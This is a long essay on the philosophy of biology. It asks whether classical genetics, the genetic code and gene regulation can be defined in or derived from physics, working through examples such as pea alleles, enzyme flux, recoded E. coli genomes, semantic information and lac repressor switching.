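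Traits and genes do not match one to one. A pea lacks the stiff lining of the pod if it has two recessive alleles of either *P* or *V*, and nobody knows which of these genes Mendel studied. *A* affects the color of the seed coat as well as the flowers. Several mutations of *A* produce white flowers, and a rare second mutation within the gene cancels the effect of the most common one. The effect of *fa* depends on a modifier gene. In one cross, 32 of 397 plants had two copies of *fa* but normal stems, apparently because they also had two recessive alleles of the modifier.

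The allele for yellow pods has a deletion beside the gene for the chlorophyll-making enzyme. The gene is intact and the protein is unaltered, but the deletion causes the cell to join RNA from a damaged neighboring gene to the enzyme gene's RNA. This reduces functional RNA for the enzyme in the pods to about 6 percent of the normal amount.

### The dispute over reduction

Philosophers began to argue about such translations before anyone had found the molecular basis of Mendel's traits. In 1969 Kenneth Schaffner argued that molecular genetics was reducing classical genetics in Nagel's sense, except that biologists would deduce a corrected version of the older theory.

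Mendel's law of independent assortment shows why it needed correcting. According to the law, a plant with the alleles *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* puts the combinations *AB*, *Ab*, *aB* and *ab* into equal numbers of its eggs and pollen grains. But genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually stay together. If the plant inherited *AB* from one parent and *ab* from the other, and a fraction *c* of its eggs and pollen carry new combinations, the frequencies are

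*AB* and *ab*: (1 − *c*)/2 each; *Ab* and *aB*: *c*/2 each.

Mendel's law is the special case *c* = 1/2.

In 1974 David Hull objected that the terms of classical genetics could not be suitably connected to DNA, because Mendelian and molecular terms correspond many-to-many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* credits the most rigorous version of this objection to Alexander Rosenberg. Many genes contribute to the red pigment in a fruit fly's eye, through branching and overlapping pathways. Rosenberg concluded that a molecular description of "the gene for red eyes" would be too intricate to explain anything in practice. He still held that the molecular facts determine the Mendelian ones, even if we cannot define Mendelian terms in a manageable way using molecular ones.

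C. Kenneth Waters observed in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* that by 1990 philosophers treated genetics as a model case of failed reduction and were drawing lessons from it for psychology. He replied that classical geneticists had never assumed a simple match between genes and traits. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant knew that red eyes require at least five genes, and claimed only that a single gene makes the difference between red and white. A reduction therefore has to translate into molecular terms a difference between alleles that makes a uniform difference to a trait, given a particular genetic background and environment. Molecular biologists routinely find such differences.

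Waters's reply succeeds for individual alleles, as the peas show. It also suggests a general definition, in which two DNA sequences at the same place in the genome are different alleles for a trait if swapping one for the other, with everything else unchanged, changes the trait. This definition covers insertions, deletions and changed bases. Applying it requires a physical description of the trait, which is easy to give for the shape of a seed but may not be for an animal's behavior.

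The word "gene" is harder to define. Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, argued that no molecular structure is common to all genes and absent from other DNA. Genes vary in length, and many stretches of the same length are not genes. Defining a gene as whatever lies between a signal to start copying DNA into RNA and a signal to stop would leave out some regulatory genes, such as the site in the bacterium *E. coli* where a protein attaches and blocks the copying of neighboring genes. A list of every actual gene would leave out possible ones, the same objection that Fodor raised about money. Kitcher's examples rule out a definition by structure alone but still allow one that refers to what the DNA does in a cell, though such a definition would need a physical account of those activities.

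In a footnote, Kitcher also raises a problem for determination. Suppose atoms in space came together by chance in exactly the arrangement of a fruit fly gene. If the result is not a gene because it does not descend from one, then a molecule's present state does not determine whether it is a gene. A dictionary that takes physical histories as input avoids this problem.

Kitcher's best-known argument concerns explanation. Before an animal or plant makes eggs, sperm or pollen, its chromosomes line up in matching pairs and the members of each pair then move apart, in a process called meiosis. Walter Sutton showed in 1903 that meiosis explains why each egg or sperm receives only one of an organism's two alleles of each gene (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999, *Sex and Death*). Meiosis also explains why genes on different chromosomes assort independently. How one pair separates normally doesn't affect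 how another does, so for two such genes each combination of alleles has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Kitcher argues that any process that pairs things and then separates them in this way produces the same frequencies, whether electromagnetic forces, nuclear forces or gravity pull them apart. The separations have no molecular feature in common, so a molecular derivation could not show that meiosis is this kind of process. He maintains that this omission would be a defect even for a reader who could follow every detail.

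The encyclopedia, drawing on Waters, objects that the molecular machinery of meiosis is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans, and that gravity plays no such role in it. Kitcher could answer that he is concerned with possible cases as well as actual ones. But his general description is already in physical terms, since it refers to bodies that pair up and move apart independently of other pairs. It omits the composition of the chromosomes, just as the formula for temperature omits the chemical identity of the atoms. Kitcher has shown that one can derive independent assortment without the molecular details, which is a reason to leave them out of the explanation but not a reason to think that the law has no physical definition or derivation.

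Molecular geneticists still rely on breeding experiments, which is a more serious difficulty for derivation. In *Heroic Antireductionism and Genetics*, Vance criticizes reductionists for assuming without argument that molecular genetics is independent of classical genetics. The work on yellow pods supports him. To test whether the allele *gp* acts through the chlorophyll gene, Feng and colleagues crossed yellow-podded peas with plants that had one disabled copy of that gene. If *gp* acted through some other gene, all the offspring should have had green pods. Ten of the 16 had yellow pods, and all ten had inherited the disabled copy.

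Biologists picked out genes by their effects on traits and then looked for the molecules, so they did not derive the concept of a gene from physics. But once they know which alleles a plant has and what those alleles do to its proteins, they can derive some Mendelian properties from chemistry.

### Why one working copy is usually enough

Dominance is one of these properties. In 1928 the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed that natural selection gradually made normal alleles dominant. In 1981 Henrik Kacser and James Burns instead derived the dominance of normal alleles over nonworking ones from how enzymes act in sequence.

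Suppose a cell turns a raw material into a product in *n* steps, each with its own enzyme. Let *S*₀ be the concentration of the raw material, *S*ₙ that of the product, and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on those of the substances in between. In the simplest case, step *i* runs at the rate *E*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ₋₁ − *S*ᵢ), where *E*ᵢ is the activity of its enzyme. Once the concentrations are steady, every step runs at the same rate *J*, the flux, so

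*S*ᵢ₋₁ − *S*ᵢ = *J*/*E*ᵢ.

Adding these equations for all the steps cancels the intermediate concentrations and leaves

*J* = (*S*₀ − *S*ₙ)/(1/*E*₁ + 1/*E*₂ + ... + 1/*E*ₙ).

If the rest of the cell keeps *S*₀ and *S*ₙ constant, the flux is proportional to 1/Σ(1/*E*ᵢ). Electric current through resistors in series follows the same formula, with 1/*E*ᵢ as the resistance of each step. When the reactions favor one direction, the formula has the same form, but each *E*ᵢ also includes the equilibrium constants of the earlier steps.

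Let ten enzymes each have an activity of 1, so the sum of the reciprocals of their activities is 10. A plant with one working and one nonworking copy of a gene has half the normal activity of that enzyme. The sum becomes 9 + 2 = 11, and the flux falls to 10/11 of normal, a loss of about 9 percent. With two nonworking copies, the flux is zero. The loss with one working copy is small because the substance before the slow step accumulates and its product becomes scarcer. The difference in concentration across that step grows by 82 percent, which makes up for most of the missing enzyme.

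If a 9 percent loss is too small to notice, the normal allele is dominant for the visible trait, though not for the amount of enzyme, which lies halfway between the two extremes. Dominance therefore depends on the trait as well as the two alleles. It also depends on the number of enzymes in the chain. With *n* equal enzymes, the plant with one working copy has *n*/(*n* + 1) of the normal flux, which is half for one enzyme, two thirds for two and 98 percent for fifty.

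People who carry one faulty allele for phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body cannot properly break down an amino acid, have half the normal amount of the enzyme and no symptoms. Cornish-Bowden (2017), in *Abstracts from the 3rd Conference on Aneuploidy and Cancer*, cites this as evidence for the theory. He also cites biotechnologists' many failed attempts to increase the output of a valuable product by making cells produce more of a supposedly rate-limiting enzyme. In the ten-enzyme chain, doubling the amount of one enzyme raises the flux by only 5 percent.

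The chlorophyll gene in peas fits the same pattern. Suppose chlorophyll is also made in ten equal steps and the amount of enzyme is proportional to the amount of functional RNA. A plant with one normal allele and one *gp* allele, which has green pods, would then have 53 percent of the normal amount of enzyme and 92 percent of the normal flux. A plant with two *gp* alleles would have 6 percent of the enzyme and 39 percent of the flux, and one with a *gp* allele and a disabled copy would have 3 and 24 percent. Both have yellow pods. Two disabled copies would give no flux, and Feng and colleagues concluded that such embryos die. Nobody has measured whether the ten steps are equal, so this calculation only illustrates the pattern and does not test it.

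The result depends on how the enzymes share control of the flux. If one of the ten enzymes has an activity of 0.1 while the others have 1, halving that activity lowers the flux by 34 percent. The simple rate law also fails when an enzyme is nearly saturated, because adding raw material then barely speeds it up. If half of an enzyme working at 80 percent of its maximum rate is lost, the remaining half can sustain at most 63 percent of the original flux. *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996) makes the general point that such kinetics can give a single enzyme a large influence on the flux.

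Kacser and Burns also assumed that one working copy gives exactly half the enzyme activity. *Allele Interaction* objects that their theory therefore cannot explain dominance that arises earlier, when the two copies of a gene affect each other's activity. The paper also argues that the theory does not easily explain dominant mutations or cases where plants or animals with two different alleles exceed both pure types. *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics* defends the theory's wide scope, arguing that if a substance in one pathway acts as a signal that changes an enzyme in another, the cause of the altered trait merely moves to a different part of the cell's chemical network.

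That defense does not cover structural proteins. The main collagen in bone consists of three chains, two of which come from the same gene. If one copy of that gene makes faulty chains that still fit into the molecule, only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the molecules have normal chains in both of those positions. The resulting brittle-bone disease is dominant. It is usually milder when the faulty copy makes no chains, because there is less collagen but all of it is normal.

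Losing half the usual amount of a protein that switches genes on and off can also cause defects. People with only one working copy of *PAX6*, a regulatory gene, are often born with little or no iris. Yet the regulatory gene *A* in peas shows ordinary dominance, and the flux formula does not explain why. If half as much of the regulator meant half as much of every enzyme that makes the pigment, the flux would fall by half, not by 9 percent. Something else must keep the flowers purple. Perhaps the pigment genes respond almost fully to half the usual amount of the regulator.

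Dominance thus has several different mechanisms, a fact Waters used against Kitcher. If explaining means unifying, as Kitcher holds, the classical account of dominance should be better than the molecular ones, because it treats all cases alike. But it treats them alike by leaving out why one copy is enough. Dominance can still be defined briefly by comparing the trait in *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* organisms, but biologists need a separate derivation for each mechanism, much as Kim expected for pain in humans and octopuses.

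## The genetic code and biological information

A biologist who knows an allele's DNA sequence can usually predict which protein a cell will make from it by looking up the bases, three at a time, in a table called the genetic code. Nearly all organisms use the same code. When biologists say that a gene carries information, they often mean that the code pairs its sequence with a particular protein. They also use the word more broadly, for instructions, signals and meaning, and it is less clear that these uses can be expressed in physical terms.

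### How a codon gets its amino acid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells ordinarily use 20 kinds. To make a protein, a cell first copies its gene into messenger RNA, which has the base U where DNA has T. The ribosome, a molecular machine, then moves along the messenger RNA three bases at a time. Each group of three is a codon, and four kinds of base give 4³ = 64 codons. In the standard code, 61 codons stand for amino acids and the other three end the chain.

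Transfer RNA (tRNA) links codons to amino acids, as Pixel Magazine's *Cientistas fazem duas cópias do código genético correr em paralelo* (2026) explains. One end of a tRNA has three bases that pair with a codon, and the other end holds an amino acid that a specialized enzyme has attached. For instance, the codon UGG pairs with a tRNA that normally carries tryptophan.

The ribosome selects a tRNA by its pairing with the codon, almost regardless of the amino acid it carries. François Chapeville, Fritz Lipmann and colleagues showed this in 1962. After an enzyme had attached cysteine to its tRNA, they chemically converted the attached cysteine into alanine, another amino acid. Ribosomes then added alanine at the codons for cysteine.

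A codon *c* stands for an amino acid *a* in a given cell if the cell contains a tRNA that pairs with *c* and an enzyme that loads this tRNA with *a*. A chemist can describe pairing and loading without using the word "code". Several molecules may compete for the same codon, so a more careful definition would give the fraction of times the ribosome adds each amino acid at *c*.

### Accident, affinity or selection

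If each codon can stand for any of the 20 amino acids or for "stop", there are 21⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁸⁴, possible codes. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that the one we have is largely a "frozen accident". Chance may have settled the assignments when organisms had only a few crude proteins. Once they had many well-adapted proteins, changing the meaning of one codon would have altered many of them at once and almost always been fatal. The code then stayed as it was, and every later organism inherited it.

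On a rival view, chemical affinity shaped the code, because amino acids tended to bind to the RNA triplets that now encode them. Michael Yarus and colleagues tested this by searching large pools of random RNA for molecules that bind a particular amino acid. For several amino acids, including arginine and isoleucine, the binding sites contained the matching triplets more often than expected by chance, but for others they did not. Affinity may therefore have influenced part of the early code. Cells no longer depend on it, since a tRNA holds the amino acid about 7 nanometers from the codon.

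Natural selection may also have favored some early codes over others. Codons that differ by one base often stand for the same or similar amino acids, so many mutations do little harm. The error minimization theory holds that the code is arranged to limit this harm. In *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026) tested the theory by building other codes outside cells and measuring the effect of mutations on a small set of proteins. Mutations had a similar effect under the standard and non-standard codes, which does not support the theory, but the experiment covered only a tiny sample of the possible codes.

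Affinity cannot have fixed every assignment, because some organisms use variants of the code. In some natural codes, UUA (normally a codon for leucine) or UCA (normally a codon for serine) ends the protein instead (Grome, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*).

### Bacteria with rewritten genomes

Most amino acids have several codons. The New York Times (2025) reports that researchers have long debated whether this redundancy serves a purpose or is an accident of history. In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, Fredens, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed some of this redundancy from *E. coli* by replacing its whole 4-million-base genome with synthetic DNA. They swapped two of the six serine codons and one of the three stop codons for synonyms, at 18,214 places. The resulting strain, Syn61, uses 59 codons for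 the 20 amino acids. In a rich medium at 37°C, it took about 1.6 times as long as its parent strain to double.

The synonyms were not fully interchangeable, and the team had to correct its scheme at seven positions. Several of the troublesome codons lay in DNA that also helps regulate a neighboring gene that the cell needs to survive. The same bases can thus have a second role that does not appear in the code table. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* describes another reduced genome, whose designers chose swaps to disturb the folding of messenger RNA near the starts of genes as little as possible.

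Syn61 also provided a test of Crick's explanation. Fredens and colleagues gave cells a tRNA and a loading enzyme that together insert an artificial amino acid at the serine codon TCG. The change was extremely toxic to the parent strain, which uses that codon throughout its genes, but harmless to Syn61, which no longer uses it. This result supports Crick's explanation that the code is frozen because so many genes depend on each codon.

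Robertson, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Sense Codon Reassignment Enables Viral Resistance and Encoded Polymer Synthesis*, then deleted the two tRNAs and the protein that normally read the three abandoned codons. The new strain first grew 1.7 times more slowly than its immediate ancestor, but further rounds of mutation and selection restored most of the lost speed. The cells could no longer read ordinary viral genes, so a mixture of five viruses that destroyed the ancestral strain had little effect on them.

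The researchers then gave the abandoned codons new meanings by adding tRNAs and matching enzymes for artificial amino acids. With three sets of these molecules, the same DNA sequence produced three different chains. Two cells can therefore contain identical genes that code for different products. The physics of the whole cell, not just of the DNA, determines what the DNA codes for, so a dictionary must include the tRNAs and enzymes in its input.

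The group built its next strain, Syn57, in 2025. *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*, an account from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that built the strain, reports that the team replaced more than 101,000 codons. The changes eliminated four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one stop codon, leaving 55 codons for the 20 amino acids. Some stretches of the new genome were hard to recode or impaired the cells' growth. The team repaired them by altering the beginnings of genes, separating overlapping genes and choosing different synonymous codons.

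Grome and colleagues reduced the stop codons instead. They started with a strain that already lacked TAG, replaced 1,195 copies of TGA with TAA, and named the result Ochre. The tRNA for tryptophan sometimes pairs with TGA by mistake, so removing TGA from the genes was not enough to free it for another use. When the researchers put the codon into a test gene, tryptophan made up about 80 percent of the amino acids that ribosomes added there. They changed a single base in that tRNA, next to the three that pair with the codon, and tryptophan no longer appeared at that position. They also altered the protein that recognizes stop codons. Ochre could then use TAG and TGA for two artificial amino acids with more than 99 percent accuracy. It took about 20 percent longer than its parent to double in a rich medium and 50 percent longer in a poor one.

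Outside cells, researchers have gone further. Pixel Magazine reports that George Church's group has made two different genetic codes work in parallel in a test tube. *Researchers clear major obstacle in genetic engineering of proteins* (Dutchen, 2026) describes a tool, based on an unexpected discovery about tRNAs, that lets a protein contain up to 34 custom amino acids.

The laws of physics permit all of these codes, so nobody could deduce the standard code from the laws alone. But given the molecules in a particular cell, the laws determine which code that cell uses, and changing one base of one tRNA is enough to change that code.

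### Polanyi and Pattee on boundary conditions

In 1968 Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the stronger claim that the sequence of DNA, and with it life, cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry. He compared DNA to a machine. A watch obeys the laws of physics, but those laws do not determine the shape of its gears, and he called that shape a boundary condition. In the same way, he argued, the chemical bonds along a strand of DNA hold any order of bases about equally well. A stretch of 1,000 bases has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², and chemistry does not determine which one occurs. Polanyi thought that a sequence can carry a message only because the bonds do not fix its order. If they did, as in a crystal, every strand would be the same and could record nothing.

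The premise that the laws of physics don't determine the order of bases in DNA is nearly right. Neighboring bases attract each other with slightly different strengths, but not by enough to dictate a sequence. It doesn't follow that the sequence is irreducible to physics, because boundary conditions are physical facts too. The laws of physics don't dictate where the rocks lie on a hillside either, and this doesn't make the hillside irreducible. The order of bases in a molecule is part of its microstate, and it has a physical history, in which enzymes copied an earlier strand and occasionally made mistakes.

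Polanyi anticipated something like this reply by separating two kinds of boundary. A saucepan bounds the soup in it, but a cook is interested in the soup. With a machine, we are interested in the boundary itself and what it makes the material do. This distinction depends on an observer's interests, so it gives no reason to think that the second kind of boundary is less physical. Polanyi's comparison of the levels of life to the way literature emerges from words and grammar has a similar weakness. McKenzie, who uses the example, cautions that it involves an outside agent who creates the new entities, whereas physical systems form theirs spontaneously.

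The physicist Howard Pattee developed Polanyi's idea by asking what distinguishes a gene from other boundary conditions. He pointed out that a gene's effect depends on the order of its bases and not on how fast the cell reads them, whereas the laws of motion describe how things change over time. He also noted that a cell needs its loading enzymes to translate the genes for those same enzymes. Pattee called this loop semantic closure, because the molecules that interpret the genes are products of that interpretation.

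The loop is a real difference between a cell and a hillside, and it can be described in terms of chemical reactions. The independence from speed is only approximate. Fredens and colleagues note that the choice between synonymous codons can affect how a protein folds while the ribosome is still making it. Pattee accepted that every molecule involved obeys physical law, but held that nobody could derive the concept of a symbol from the laws, which apply equally to all of a molecule's motions and do not single out the order of its bases. His objection to derivation still allows a physical definition of a symbol, and the recoding experiments supply much of one.

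### Information without meaning

In 1948 the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon gave a precise measure of information. For a source that produces each symbol *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The information one variable carries about another is how much knowing the first reduces the uncertainty about the second. Later writers named this quantity mutual information, and it is the same in both directions.

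Suppose all 64 codons are equally likely. The uncertainty about the codon is then log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Someone who sees only the resulting amino acid cannot always tell which codon produced it. Leucine, serine and arginine have six codons each, five amino acids have four, isoleucine and "stop" have three, nine amino acids have two, and the remaining two have one. The average uncertainty that remains is

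(18 log₂ 6 + 20 log₂ 4 + 6 log₂ 3 + 18 log₂ 2)/64 = 1.78 bits.

The standard code therefore passes on 6 − 1.78 = 4.22 bits per codon. The same calculation for the 57 codons of Syn57 starts from 5.83 bits and also gives 4.22. Removing seven codons reduced the code's redundancy but barely changed its capacity to specify proteins. Real genes use some codons more than others, which changes the figures somewhat.

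Mutual information is easy to define physically. Once we specify which physical states count as the codon and which as the product, we can calculate it from how often they occur together. But it doesn't measure meaning. If all 20 amino acids exchanged places in the code table, the codons would still pass on 4.22 bits, but nearly every protein in the cell would be useless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, point out that Shannon deliberately set meaning aside because the engineering problem was to transmit messages accurately, whatever they meant.

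### Whether genes are special

In 2000 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith defended the idea that genes carry information in a richer sense than Shannon's. He compared a genome to a program that an engineer writes to do a job, with natural selection in the engineer's place. A DNA sequence carries information about an organism's form because selection preserved that sequence for its effects on the form. Temperature and food also influence how an animal develops, but in general no process selected them for those effects.

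The philosopher Paul Griffiths objected that environmental causes carry information as much as genes do. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines the sex of the young. Suppose that half the nests are cool and produce only males, and the other half are warm and produce only females. By Shannon's measure, the sex of a hatchling then carries one bit of information about the temperature, in the same sense that an amino acid carries information about a codon. Which cause counts as the signal and which as the background depends on which varies and which stays fixed.

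Maynard Smith's appeal to selection excludes the weather, but Griffiths replied that it still doesn't single out genes. Parents also pass on chemical marks that switch genes off, and some animals choose a nest site or a host for their young. If selection favored these for their effects on offspring, they also carry information on Maynard Smith's account. Griffiths is right about this broad sense of "information", but genes have a narrower claim to carry it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that the idea of a code is justified for the step from DNA to the order of amino acids, but not for later steps, from protein to wing or behavior. No table assigns a wing shape to each triplet of bases, and a protein's effect on the body depends on much else in the cell and its surroundings.

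Maynard Smith's account belongs to what philosophers call teleosemantics, which ties meaning to past selection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate it with a frog that snaps at small black spots. A spot means "fly" to the frog because the ancestors that snapped at spots caught flies. They set this approach aside because it does not apply to systems that never evolved, such as a synthetic organism, and because it defines meaning by a system's past rather than by what the system does now. A dictionary may take histories as input, so the second objection does not disqualify teleosemantics as a translation, though it would need a physical account of selection.

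### A physical definition of meaning

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose instead that information is meaningful to a system if the system needs it to go on existing. Their definition can be applied in four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time and the starting probabilities of their joint states.
2. Choose a "viability function", a number that expresses how well the system has kept itself in existence by the end of the period. They mainly use the negative of the system's entropy, −*H*.
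3. Scramble the correlations between system and environment at the start, leave the laws of motion unchanged, and see how much viability falls.
4. Scramble only some of the correlations, in every possible way, and find the version that preserves the fewest bits without any loss of viability. Those bits are the semantic information.

A hypothetical animal's food lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and its memory records the correct side. If it finds the food, it ends the day in one particular resting state. If it doesn't, it dies and decays, and its matter ends up in any of 1,024 equally likely states. With an accurate memory the animal always eats, so the final entropy is zero. If someone scrambles the memory, it eats half the time, and the final entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, one bit for whether it lived and an average of five for the state of its remains. The one bit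 in its memory therefore adds six bits of viability, measured by the reduction in final entropy.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider a similar animal that has one bit of information about the food and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival. Shannon's measure gives 1,001 bits. Complete scrambling shows that some of these bits matter, but not which ones. Partial scrambling shows that all but the bit about the food can be removed without affecting the animal's survival, so it has one bit of semantic information.

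The method draws distinctions that most people would want. Moving rocks from one field to another hardly changes how soon they crumble, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would persist about as well over the next hour. The correlations between these objects and their surroundings therefore have little value for their persistence. Birds that remember where they hid food, however, would be more likely to starve if moved to a strange forest. This value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. A second version of the definition covers information that a system gathers over time. It scrambles what the environment passes to the system at each step, instead of the system's initial correlations with its surroundings.

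In 2023 Damian Sowinski and colleagues applied this second version to a computer model of an agent that searches for food with a sensor. They measured the agent's viability by its expected lifetime and added noise to the sensor. Up to a critical level of noise, the agent lived almost as long as before, but beyond that level its lifetime dropped sharply. Much of what the sensor recorded was therefore unnecessary for survival.

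One objection is that somebody has to choose the system, the period and the measure of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist supplies this measure, which they call the viability function. They answer that, unlike the goals economists assign to traders, it applies to any physical system, and that an agent has to continue existing to reach almost any goal. They also suggest that scientists might choose the system's boundary and the period objectively, by finding those that give the most semantic information, and might derive the viability function from how the system and its environment change over time.

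Negative entropy can be defined without biology, but it is an imperfect proxy for survival. As they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could change from one into the other without any loss of viability by this measure. A bird frozen in a block of ice would also have low entropy. The alternative they discuss is the probability that the system is in one of the states in which it can maintain itself. This is closer to what biologists mean, but someone must first identify those states, which they call an "incredibly challenging problem" even for *E. coli*. The definition is therefore fully physical when it uses entropy, but it fits life better when a biologist lists the viable states, which relies on biological knowledge that a derivation was supposed to supply.

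### Information as the mark of life

Some scientists think information sets biology apart from physics and chemistry. In 2008 the geneticist Paul Nurse called on biologists to look beyond lists of molecules and work out how cells gather, store and use information, much as an engineer works out the logic of a circuit. His proposal is about how to explain cells, and it is compatible with a complete physical description of them.

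The physicist Paul Davies and the astrobiologist Sara Walker argued in 2013 that life began when information gained control over the matter that carries it. Davies has since suggested that explaining this may require new physical laws. The recoding experiments give no sign of such laws. Researchers changed what genes mean by changing tRNAs and enzymes, and the cells responded as expected from ordinary chemistry. If information moved molecules in some way beyond known physics, particles in cells would deviate from the known equations, and nobody has observed that. Davies's claim that living things differ from rocks in how they use information is better supported. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure expresses this difference without new laws, although by that measure a robot that steers itself toward a charging station would also differ from a rock.

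In 2015, the physicist Chiara Marletto used constructor theory to address whether special laws are needed. This approach, which David Deutsch began, states physical laws in terms of which transformations are possible or impossible. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as an enzyme can. A physical system can hold information if it has a set of states that can be changed into one another and copied to other systems. DNA meets this definition, which does not refer to an observer or to meaning.

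Marletto asked whether organisms could reproduce accurately under laws that contain no biological designs. She concluded that they could, provided the laws allow information to be stored in separate units, like the bases of DNA, so that errors can be corrected one unit at a time. The organism must also contain a recipe that it both copies and follows to build the rest of itself. John von Neumann had described the same two uses of a recipe in his theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Marletto's result shows that life is possible without laws made for it, but not how to tell from the microstate of a particular cell what its molecules mean.

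## Protein switches and the nerve impulse

The genetic code determines which protein a cell can make from a gene, but not when the cell makes it. *E. coli* produces the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. The cell does one thing if a signal is present and another if it is absent. Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, calls this branching logic and gives it as a reason why a dictionary from physics would leave out information. He holds that the laws of physics allow such logic, but that neither those laws nor a detailed list of particle positions entails it.

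### Rules of the form "if, then, else"

Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, write the logic in a general form:

given a context *C*, if *T*(*X*) then *F*₁(*Y*), else *F*₂(*Z*).

*T* is a test that the variable *X* passes or fails, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are two courses of events. For example, if blood sugar is too high, the body releases insulin, and if the right catalyst is present, a reaction goes ahead. Such rules can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and Ellis and Kopel find them at every level from molecules to whole animals.

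They argue that physics has no such logic because in classical mechanics each starting state has exactly one future, so nothing branches. But an "if, then, else" rule only requires that two different states, one with the signal and one without, have different futures, like two balls released on opposite sides of the ridge between two valleys.

Ellis and Kopel also compare cells with water, which is solid, liquid or gas depending on its temperature and pressure. They point out that the physics of water fixes its freezing point, whereas evolution set the temperature that the human body maintains. This is a better argument because it concerns where a threshold came from, but it does not show that the threshold lacks a physical definition in the body as it now exists.

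They add that higher-level logic comes from "black boxing" and not from coarse-graining. For example, one protein may control whether a cell converts one substance into another through a chain of intermediate steps, and anyone who knows this rule can ignore the intermediates. But ignoring them groups together all the microstates that differ only in the intermediates, which is coarse-graining in the sense that a dictionary requires.

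### A protein with two shapes

Statistical mechanics can produce a rule of this kind. In 1965 Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that certain proteins flip between two shapes, one active and one inactive. A small molecule can bind to either shape but binds more tightly to one, so adding it shifts the balance toward that shape.

The derivation starts from Boltzmann's rule that at temperature *T* the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−energy/*kT*). Let the inactive shape have an energy *ε* above the active one. With no small molecules around, the two shapes have relative weights of 1 (active) and e^(−*ε*/*kT*) (inactive). Each binding site is either empty, with weight 1, or full, with weight *c*/*K*, where *c* is the concentration of the small molecule and *K* is the concentration at which the site is full half the time. *K* has the value *K*ₐ in the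 active shape and *K*ᵢ in the inactive one. The weights of *n* independent sites multiply, so the fraction of proteins in the active shape is

*p* = (1 + *c*/*K*ₐ)ⁿ / [(1 + *c*/*K*ₐ)ⁿ + e^(−*ε*/*kT*)(1 + *c*/*K*ᵢ)ⁿ].

If *K*ᵢ is smaller than *K*ₐ, the molecule binds more tightly to the inactive shape and turns the protein off. If *K*ᵢ is larger, it turns the protein on.

The lac repressor of *E. coli* is such a protein. In its active shape it sits on the DNA at the start of the lactose genes and blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. A molecule that inactivates the repressor, called an inducer, therefore switches the genes on. If a cell contains *R* repressors, each of which can also rest at any of *N* other places on the genome, the activity of the gene as a fraction of its activity without repressors is

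activity = 1/[1 + *p*(*R*/*N*)e^*b*],

where *b* is the energy, in units of *kT*, by which the repressor prefers its proper site to the rest of the DNA. The formula neglects the weak binding of the inactive repressor, and it assumes that RNA polymerase occupies the start of the gene only a small part of the time.

*Tuning Transcriptional Regulation through Signaling* (Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) reports *K*ₐ = 139 and *K*ᵢ = 0.53 micromoles per liter and *ε* = 4.5 *kT* for a repressor with two binding sites. With 260 repressors, *N* = 4.6 million and *b* = 13.9, the two formulas give the following values.

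| Inducer (micromoles per liter) | Active repressors | Gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% | 91% |

At the two ends of the table, the cell follows the rule "if there is inducer, make the protein; otherwise don't". In between, the response is gradual. Ellis and Kopel accept that real molecular switches have smooth response curves and consider the sharp rule a good approximation. In this derivation, the approximation follows from energies, concentrations and a temperature.

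### Eighteen strains of bacteria

Razo-Mejia and colleagues tested the formula on 18 strains of *E. coli*. Each strain had one of six repressor counts, from 22 to 1,740 per cell, and one of three binding sites of different strengths. The gene made a yellow fluorescent protein instead of the digestive enzymes, so the cells' brightness showed how active the gene was. The inducer was IPTG, an artificial molecule similar to the natural inducer.

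They took the repressor numbers and binding energies from their laboratory's earlier experiments. They also took *ε* from older data, because many combinations of *ε*, *K*ₐ and *K*ᵢ fit a single response curve equally well. They fitted the remaining two parameters, *K*ₐ and *K*ᵢ, to one strain, with 260 repressors and the site of middle strength. They then predicted the curves of the other 17 strains without adjusting any parameters.

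For 260 repressors and no inducer, the formula predicts gene activity of 0.4 percent with the strongest site and 52 percent with the weakest. The predictions matched the measurements well for most strains with the two stronger sites, but were systematically off for the weakest site and for the strains with 1,220 or 1,740 repressors. Refitting all the constants together reduced these errors, which suggests that some of the older values were imprecise. The curves for the weakest site still had the wrong steepness, however. The team tried several explanations, such as binding by inactive repressors and changes in gene number as cells grow, but none worked.

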